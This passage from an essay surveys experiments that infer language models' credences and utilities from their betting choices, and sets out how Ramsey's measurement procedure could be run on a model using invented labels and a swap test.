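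| Act if the probability is at least | A miss costs, compared with a false alarm | The bet wins, against a loss of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times as much | 2 points |
| 20% | 4 times as much | 4 points |
| 10% | 9 times as much | 9 points |
| 5% | 19 times as much | 19 points |

A bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 breaks even at a credence of 1/3, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Someone who values every point equally should therefore make the same choice in all three columns of a row.

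Smolin and Wilder write z for the hidden number, which lies between 0 and 1. They assume that the chance of acting on a given decision prompt rises with z according to

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Each decision prompt has its own a and its own positive b. A large b makes the chance of acting jump sharply near some value of z, and a small b makes it drift upward. The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of z equals −a/b, and they take this value of z as its actual threshold for that prompt. They assume that the reported probability varies around z, with z as its average. Given z, the sixteen answers are independent, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

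They estimated these quantities from about two thirds of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from a model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the answers. For the most capable of nine models, the predictions put a pair of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves did not improve the predictions.

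When the formula was fitted to two of the three ways of expressing a threshold, or to two of the three domains, it could still predict the strongest models' choices in the remaining one. Its predictions were noticeably worse for weaker models.

For the best models, the numerical report alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test with the inferred number in place of a single report, the strongest models' decisions added very little information about the truth, with an average violation below 5% of the rate at which the event occurred. This fits the suspicion that variation between conversations caused part of the failure in the clinical tests, though the tasks and models were different.

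Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which they could read all sixteen of a model's answers. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and none for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the comparison of strong and weak models calls for caution.

### Caution or a misreported credence

A model may be predictable and still not do what the prompt asks. Smolin and Wilder plotted three models' actual thresholds against the instructed ones. The thresholds of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, were close to the instructed ones in all three columns of the plot. Those of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and depended on the prompt's wording. Weaker models often needed a higher z before acting when the prompt called the choice a bet.

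An obvious explanation is caution, and Smolin and Wilder mention it in a footnote without endorsing it. But the scale of z comes from the reported probabilities, so a raised threshold means only that the model declines bets on events to which it gives a fairly high *reported* probability. Suppose one model reports its credences accurately and counts a lost point twice as heavily as a point won. It accepts the bet that wins 2 points only if

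credence × 2 > (1 − credence) × 2,

which requires a credence above 50%. For the bets that win 4, 9 and 19 points, it needs 33%, 18% and 10%.

A second model values every point equally but overstates its credences by doubling the odds. When its credence is 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2, it reports odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. Credences of 20%, 10% and 5% become reports of 33%, 18% and 10%. These four credences are the bets' break-even points, and the model accepts each bet exactly when its credence passes that bet's break-even point. Its reported probabilities at those points match the cautious model's. Offering bets at more odds would not distinguish the two models.

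The other columns of the table don't settle the matter, because an overstated credence need not raise every threshold. When a prompt tells a model to act if the probability is at least 20%, the model can compare 20% with the probability it would report. It then follows the instruction perfectly, however the reported number relates to its credence. The same is true if it uses that number to calculate costs. In that case only the bet would depend on the credence, so only the bet would show a shift.

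The data do not favour this explanation over caution, but they cannot rule it out. Offering the model a choice between two bets with the same prizes, one on the event and one on a known chance, would remove the effect of how it weighs gains and losses. None of the sixteen prompts offered such a choice.

There is some independent reason to question the use of reported probabilities as the anchor. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The reports followed the decision to commit more closely than they followed whether the answer was right. Kumaran studied a model's confidence in its own answers, which may work differently from its estimate of a patient's risk. Still, if a reported probability partly expresses willingness to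 act, it is a poor scale for measuring that willingness.

### Credence within a single line of reasoning

The comparisons so far treat a model as having one credence per case, but its reasoning is partly random and may lead it to a different view each time. Smolin and Wilder tested this with a branching experiment on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in a domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability, which gave 750 probabilities for each model in each domain.

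The five answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were typically more alike than answers that followed different pieces, and the shared text accounted for about half of the variance within a case. If a model's answers for one patient had a standard deviation of 0.10, for example, fixing the reasoning text would reduce it to about 0.07.

They then had each model write twenty pieces of reasoning per case, and followed each piece with all sixteen prompts. Reports and decisions predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same piece of reasoning. They still helped predict each other when they followed different pieces of reasoning about the same case. Much of a model's apparent credence therefore belongs to the model rather than to one conversation.

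If the model reports a probability and bets in separate conversations, as in the clinical tests, a mismatch may only mean that it reasoned differently the second time. If it does both in one answer, as in the tests on small models, it may choose the bet to fit the number it has just written, so agreement is weaker evidence of what would have guided the bet had nobody asked for a number. An experimenter can avoid both problems by asking for the probability and the bet separately after the same piece of reasoning, provided that reasoning doesn't state a probability.

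## Which preconditions can be checked in a language model

The experiments on language models described so far all rely on a reported probability at some point. Ramsey's method infers credence from choices alone, but like de Finetti's and Savage's methods, it requires the subject to meet certain conditions. An observer can test some of these conditions on a language model by offering it more choices, and has to assume the others.

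### Prizes that nobody pays

The Stanford students kept their winnings, but a model that chooses a bet for $100 receives nothing. Yamin and colleagues assumed no particular utility in their clinical tests, partly because they think it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulated task.

Choices can still show whether the prizes named in a prompt make any difference. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between a sure sum and a gamble with an even chance of two other outcomes, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. Five of the models took the gamble on at least 94% of trials when it had the higher expected value, and on at most 10% when it had the lower. Llama 4 Maverick took it on 32% and 23% of trials, respectively. The prizes hardly affected its choices, so none of the three classic methods would work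 on a model like that.

Asking a model how much it values a prize is less reliable. Marks and Vollberg also had the models rate how good or bad each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. When each sum had its own prompt, the models often gave even small sums nearly the most extreme rating. When two of the models rated all the sums in one prompt, their ratings were almost proportional to the sums. The ratings did not reliably predict the models' choices better than the sums did.

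A model that chooses as if it wanted £12 may only be working out what someone who wanted £12 would do. Smolin and Wilder describe an "interpretationist" view in philosophy, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On that view, consistent choices between imaginary bets are evidence of real desires. Someone who rejects the view can still use these choices to predict what the model will do, but must check that the credence inferred from them also guides the model's decisions when no money is involved.

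### Whether expected utility fits the choices

Choices can test this condition directly. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested four requirements that together guarantee an expected-utility scale for gambles with stated chances:

- The model can rank any two options.
- Its rankings don't run in a circle.
- If it ranks one option above a second and the second above a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
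- Mixing two options with the same third outcome doesn't change which one it prefers.

The popular choices in Allais's problem violate the last requirement. Models complied more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Tak and colleagues concluded that models that skip this step often fail basic requirements of rationality, and they estimated utilities only for models that reasoned first.

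The experiments mainly used a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. When offered a choice between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one, the model switched to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum. Its fitted utility for money was close to linear, and it took stated probabilities nearly at face value.

Prices for gambles with a single prize cannot establish both of those results at once. Suppose another model values money by its square root and gives a chance p of the better prize a weight of √p. It finds a sure sum S as good as a chance p of a prize G when

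√S = √p × √G,

which gives S = p × G. It therefore names the same prices as a model that values every dollar equally and takes each chance at face value.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments. Each prompt gave an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies, and the model had to answer immediately with a single letter. The models rejected investments that were worse on both counts, and their rankings contained almost no cycles. All twelve were risk averse, to different degrees. Qwen3's utility was nearly linear in the other study, perhaps because it reasoned before answering, although the tasks also differed.

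Buchanan and Foster also found that moving an option to a different position in the list could change the value a model gave it, and that adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These changes seldom reversed a preference unless the model was close to indifference. This is awkward for Ramsey's method, which relies on finding the points at which a subject is indifferent.

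Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility instead of asking whether they follow it perfectly. In his model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal

α × (difference in their expected utilities).

An agent with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large α almost always chooses the better option. He estimated α, the agent's beliefs and its utilities together from simulated choices, so he knew the true values. He recovered α well but the beliefs and utilities poorly, because a change in the beliefs could make up for a change in the utilities. Ramsey faced the same difficulty with money bets.

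Helzner then added gambles with stated chances. In principle these reveal utilities separately from beliefs, but with a realistic number of choices they narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%. He also applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, having each model sort insurance claims and bet on urns like Ellsberg's at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. He found a clear pattern in how α changed with temperature in only two of the four combinations of model and task. Adding more choices of the same kind is therefore a poor way to separate belief from value. Ramsey instead chose his questions so that the credence would cancel out.

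### A neutral event with credence one half

We can check this condition in a language model with the swap test, much as the Stanford group did with a marked die. A model may favour heads over tails because of how often each word appears in its training text, so invented labels are safer.

The prompt also has to give the chances. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3 a choice between a gamble with a known even chance and one with an unknown mix of winning and losing outcomes, it strongly preferred the known chance. If a prompt said only that one of two labels would come up, a model with this preference might pass the swap test because it had equally little information about both labels. It might then give the better prize a weight well below one half, which would distort every midpoint prize. An observer can avoid this by stating in the prompt that a program picks one of the two labels with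 equal chance, then using the swap test to check that the model's choices fit that statement.

The same preference would distort Savage's comparison with coin sequences and Anscombe and Aumann's comparison with a roulette wheel, so an observer who uses either method on a model must apply it to not-E as well as E.

### Whether the offer changes the credence

An observer can ask a model for a probability with and without a bet in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues did this and found that payoffs shifted the probabilities that small models reported. The untrained models' probabilities still shifted by 0.10 to 0.27 when the prompt asked them to reason first or showed them a worked example.

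Their calculation removes the random variation in a model's answers. Suppose each answer varies around the same credence with a standard deviation of 0.10. Even if the payoffs had no effect, the typical gap between a single answer given with them and the average of five given without them would be

√(2/π) × √(0.10² + 0.10²/5) ≈ 0.09.

If the observed gap averaged 0.20, they would attribute √(0.20² − 0.09²), or about 0.18, to the payoffs.

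This test requires reported probabilities, because choices alone can reveal that an offer changes the model's credence only if the change depends on the size of the stakes. For example, a model might prefer $1 on E to $1 on any five of eight coin sequences, but have the opposite preference when the prize is $100. If every offer changed the credence by the same amount, no choice would reveal the change, because every choice includes an offer. Asking each question in a new conversation doesn't help, because an offer can still influence the answer to the question that contains it.

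### Whether small sums count in proportion

De Finetti's method requires the subject to value small sums in proportion to their size. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families nine contracts in a row, each for a short piece of code. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Before each contract, the model reported its chance of success and accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve only half of them.

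For each amount of profit w that a model had made so far, they found the reported probability t that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted most decisions. The researchers assumed that a model at its threshold is indifferent, so that

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Applying this equation one dollar at a time gave each model's utility. Someone who values every dollar equally has a threshold of 0.50, but the fitted utilities showed risk aversion in every model at every level of profit.

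Suppose a model's threshold is 0.70 at every level of profit. The equation then implies that each dollar is worth 3/7 as much as the one before. If the next dollar is worth 1 unit, all the dollars the model could ever win are together worth at most 1 + 3/7 + (3/7)² + … = 1.75 units, but the dollar it would lose is worth 7/3, or about 2.33, units. The model would therefore refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $1 or winning any sum, however large, much like the woman in Rabin's example. Marks and Vollberg found that many models readily accept favourable gambles for similar sums, so the value of money is probably not the whole explanation.

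The instructions may explain some of the caution, since Barkan and colleagues told the models to maximise profit but also to decline any contract on which they were "not confident". The calculation also treats the reported probabilities as the models' beliefs, although every model overestimated how often it would succeed. As with Smolin and Wilder's bets, a model that overstated its credences would look cautious even if it valued every dollar equally. The researchers acknowledge that reported confidence may not guide the decisions, but they take the close fit between the two as evidence that it does. The fit would be just as close if a model always overstated its credence in the same way.

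Marks and Vollberg tested models on gambles that had the same expected value as the sure sum. Most models took these gambles on only 11% to 38% of trials. These models may always take the sure sum when the expected values are equal, or they may value extra money less as the sums grow. To find out, an observer could make the gamble slightly better, as the Stanford group did. If an extra penny is enough to change the choice, the model's caution would hardly affect the price it puts on a gamble.

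De Finetti also requires the subject to buy and sell at the same price. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 to price ordinary objects, it gave lower prices for selling than for buying, the opposite of what people usually do. They suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to set low selling prices. If a model priced bets in the same way, an opponent could buy a ticket from it for 40 cents and sell the same ticket back to it for 60 cents.

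A model owns nothing unless the prompt says otherwise, so the prompt determines whether a stake is small. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model $100 of capital in its prompts and asks for the most it would pay for a gamble with prizes of up to $100. That stake is too large for de Finetti's method. An observer can state a larger fortune in the prompt, but must then compare the model's prices under different fortunes to check that the stated figure affects them.

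### Whether one subject makes all the choices

The classic methods combine many choices into one measurement, so they assume that the same subject made all the choices. Smolin and Wilder discuss whether to attribute a belief to the model as a whole, to a single conversation, or to a character the model is playing. Their branching experiment suggests that a model's credence in a case depends partly on the reasoning it happens to write, so each new conversation may produce a slightly different subject.

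In the swap test, such variation can look like indifference. Suppose a model concludes in half of its conversations that one label is much more likely, and in the other half that the other label is. It then chooses each bet 50% of the time, although it has a strong preference in every conversation. Slightly improving one bet distinguishes this case from indifference. An indifferent model should shift towards the better bet, but a model whose strong preference varies between conversations will keep choosing each bet about half the time.

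The instructions at the start of the conversation can also change how a model chooses. When Tak and colleagues told models to act as if they felt mild fear, the models never chose to gamble. Utilities measured under one set of instructions may therefore not apply under another. Ramsey's procedure needs the same instructions throughout, and its results describe the model under those instructions.

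### Whether a prize is worth the same whatever happens

Choices between bets cannot test whether a subject's utilities are state-independent, because for any credence strictly between 0 and 1 there is a possible subject with that credence who would make the same choices. Yamin and colleagues' clinical tests avoid the assumption of state-independence by letting the value of a diagnosis depend on whether the patient is ill.

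The assumption may well fail for language models. Training might make a model value any prize less if a patient is ill, and its bets on the illness would understate its credence. An observer can pick an event that the model is unlikely to care about, such as the result of an old football match, but people who consult a model about patients want to know its beliefs about patients.

To use Elliott's adjusted prizes, the observer would have to ask the model what sum with the patient ill would be as good as $100 with the patient well. If the model cares about the patient, there may be no such sum. If it names one, the observer has to trust the answer, but the ratings in Marks and Vollberg's study depended heavily on what else was in the prompt.

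### How to run Ramsey's procedure on a model

Language models have one advantage over people as subjects, because a model that makes each choice in a new conversation has no memory of the others. Before he introduced the ethically neutral proposition, Ramsey explained that someone with a credence of 7/10 in a proposition acts as he would choose to act if he had to do the same thing ten times, with the proposition true in seven of them. Ramsey added that we may have to suppose that the person has no memory of the earlier occasions. People do remember their earlier choices, which is why the Stanford experimenters kept changing dice.

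Memory affects models' answers when they have it. Barkan and colleagues kept all nine contracts in one conversation, and after several contracts Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, far fewer than at first. Marks and Vollberg found that a model's ratings became closer to proportional to the money when its earlier ratings were in the prompt.

No one appears to have published an attempt to run Ramsey's whole procedure on a language model, but it could work as follows. The observer tells the model that a program will pick one of two invented labels, ZUF or KEB, with equal chance. The labels are new because the Stanford syllables appear in published accounts, so a model may have been trained on them. The observer then offers a choice between a bet that pays $100 on ZUF and one that pays $100 on KEB, each paying nothing otherwise. Each choice takes place in a new conversation. Half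 of the prompts list the ZUF bet first, and half list the KEB bet first. Within each half, the prompts alternate which label they mention first when describing the draw. The observer repeats the test with other pairs of prizes, such as $25 or nothing, and $100 or $49.

If the model passes, the observer looks for the sure sum that the model treats as equal to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The observer finds the quarter and three-quarter points in the same way, then checks that the midpoint between them is the original sum. The table shows how four hypothetical models would answer.

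| Gamble between | Values every dollar equally | Values money by its square root | Values every dollar equally, gives the better prize a weight of 0.30 | Square-root value, gives a chance p the weight √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $100 | $50 | $25 | $30 | $50 |
| $0 and the midpoint | $25 | $6.25 | $9 | $25 |
| The midpoint and $100 | $75 | $56.25 | $51 | $83.58 |
| The quarter and three-quarter points | $50 | $25 | $21.60 | $62.87 |

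The models in the first two columns pass the check, and the other two fail. The last model answers the first two questions the same way as the model that values every dollar equally, so an observer who asked only those questions could not tell them apart. If a model passes, the observer can use the utility scale to find the utility of its price for a ticket on E, as with the example subject's $49, and do the same for not-E.

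A failure at each stage would mean something different.

| What the model does | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Usually picks the bet listed first | Its choices depend on position, so an overall rate of 50% does not show indifference |
| Favours the same label with every pair of prizes | It thinks that label more likely, or values prizes more when it comes up; other labels may work |
| Favours a label with some prizes but not others | The label changes the value of some prizes, or the model is inconsistent; the label cannot serve as a coin |
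| Still picks each bet half the time after one improves | Its preferences vary between conversations, or its choices hardly respond to the prizes |
| Takes the sure sum however small it is | It has no midpoint prize, so the observer cannot build a utility scale |
| Fails the quarter and three-quarter check | It does not give the two labels equal weight, or does not maximise expected utility; the numbers are not utilities |
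| Gives credences in E and not-E that do not add up to 1, or that change with the prizes | By Ramsey's standard, it has no credence in E to measure |

The observer can never prove that a model is exactly indifferent. Distinguishing a choice rate of 50% from one of 55% takes about 780 answers, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing three pairs of prizes would therefore take about 2,340 conversations.

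A choice rate of 55% can imply different credences depending on α, Helzner's term for how sharply the model responds to differences in value. Suppose that, for the model, receiving nothing has a utility of 0, receiving $100 has a utility of 1, and the credence in ZUF is c. The two bets in the swap test then differ in expected utility by 2c − 1. In Helzner's formula, a choice rate of 55% means that α × (2c − 1) is about 0.2. If α is 10, the credence is 0.51, which is close enough to one half for most purposes. If α is 1, the credence is 0.60.

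To estimate α, the observer can add $10 to one of the two prizes. For a model that values every dollar equally and has credence one half in each label, this raises the bet's expected utility by 0.05. The model would choose that bet about 62% of the time if α is 10, but only about 51% if α is 1.

Anyone can download and inspect an open-weight model. Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each answer directly from such a model's internal scores, so one run replaces hundreds of sampled answers. But this gives the exact rate only when the model answers immediately, and models that reason first tend to be more consistent. An observer could have the model reason through the question many times and read the probability of each choice after each attempt. The spread of those probabilities would show whether a rate of 50% came from indifference or from strong preferences that differ between conversations.

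Buchanan and Foster also trained an open-weight model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels. An observer could test the procedure on such a model. If the midpoint prizes did not reproduce the risk attitude it was trained to have, there would be little reason to trust them for a model whose utilities nobody knows.
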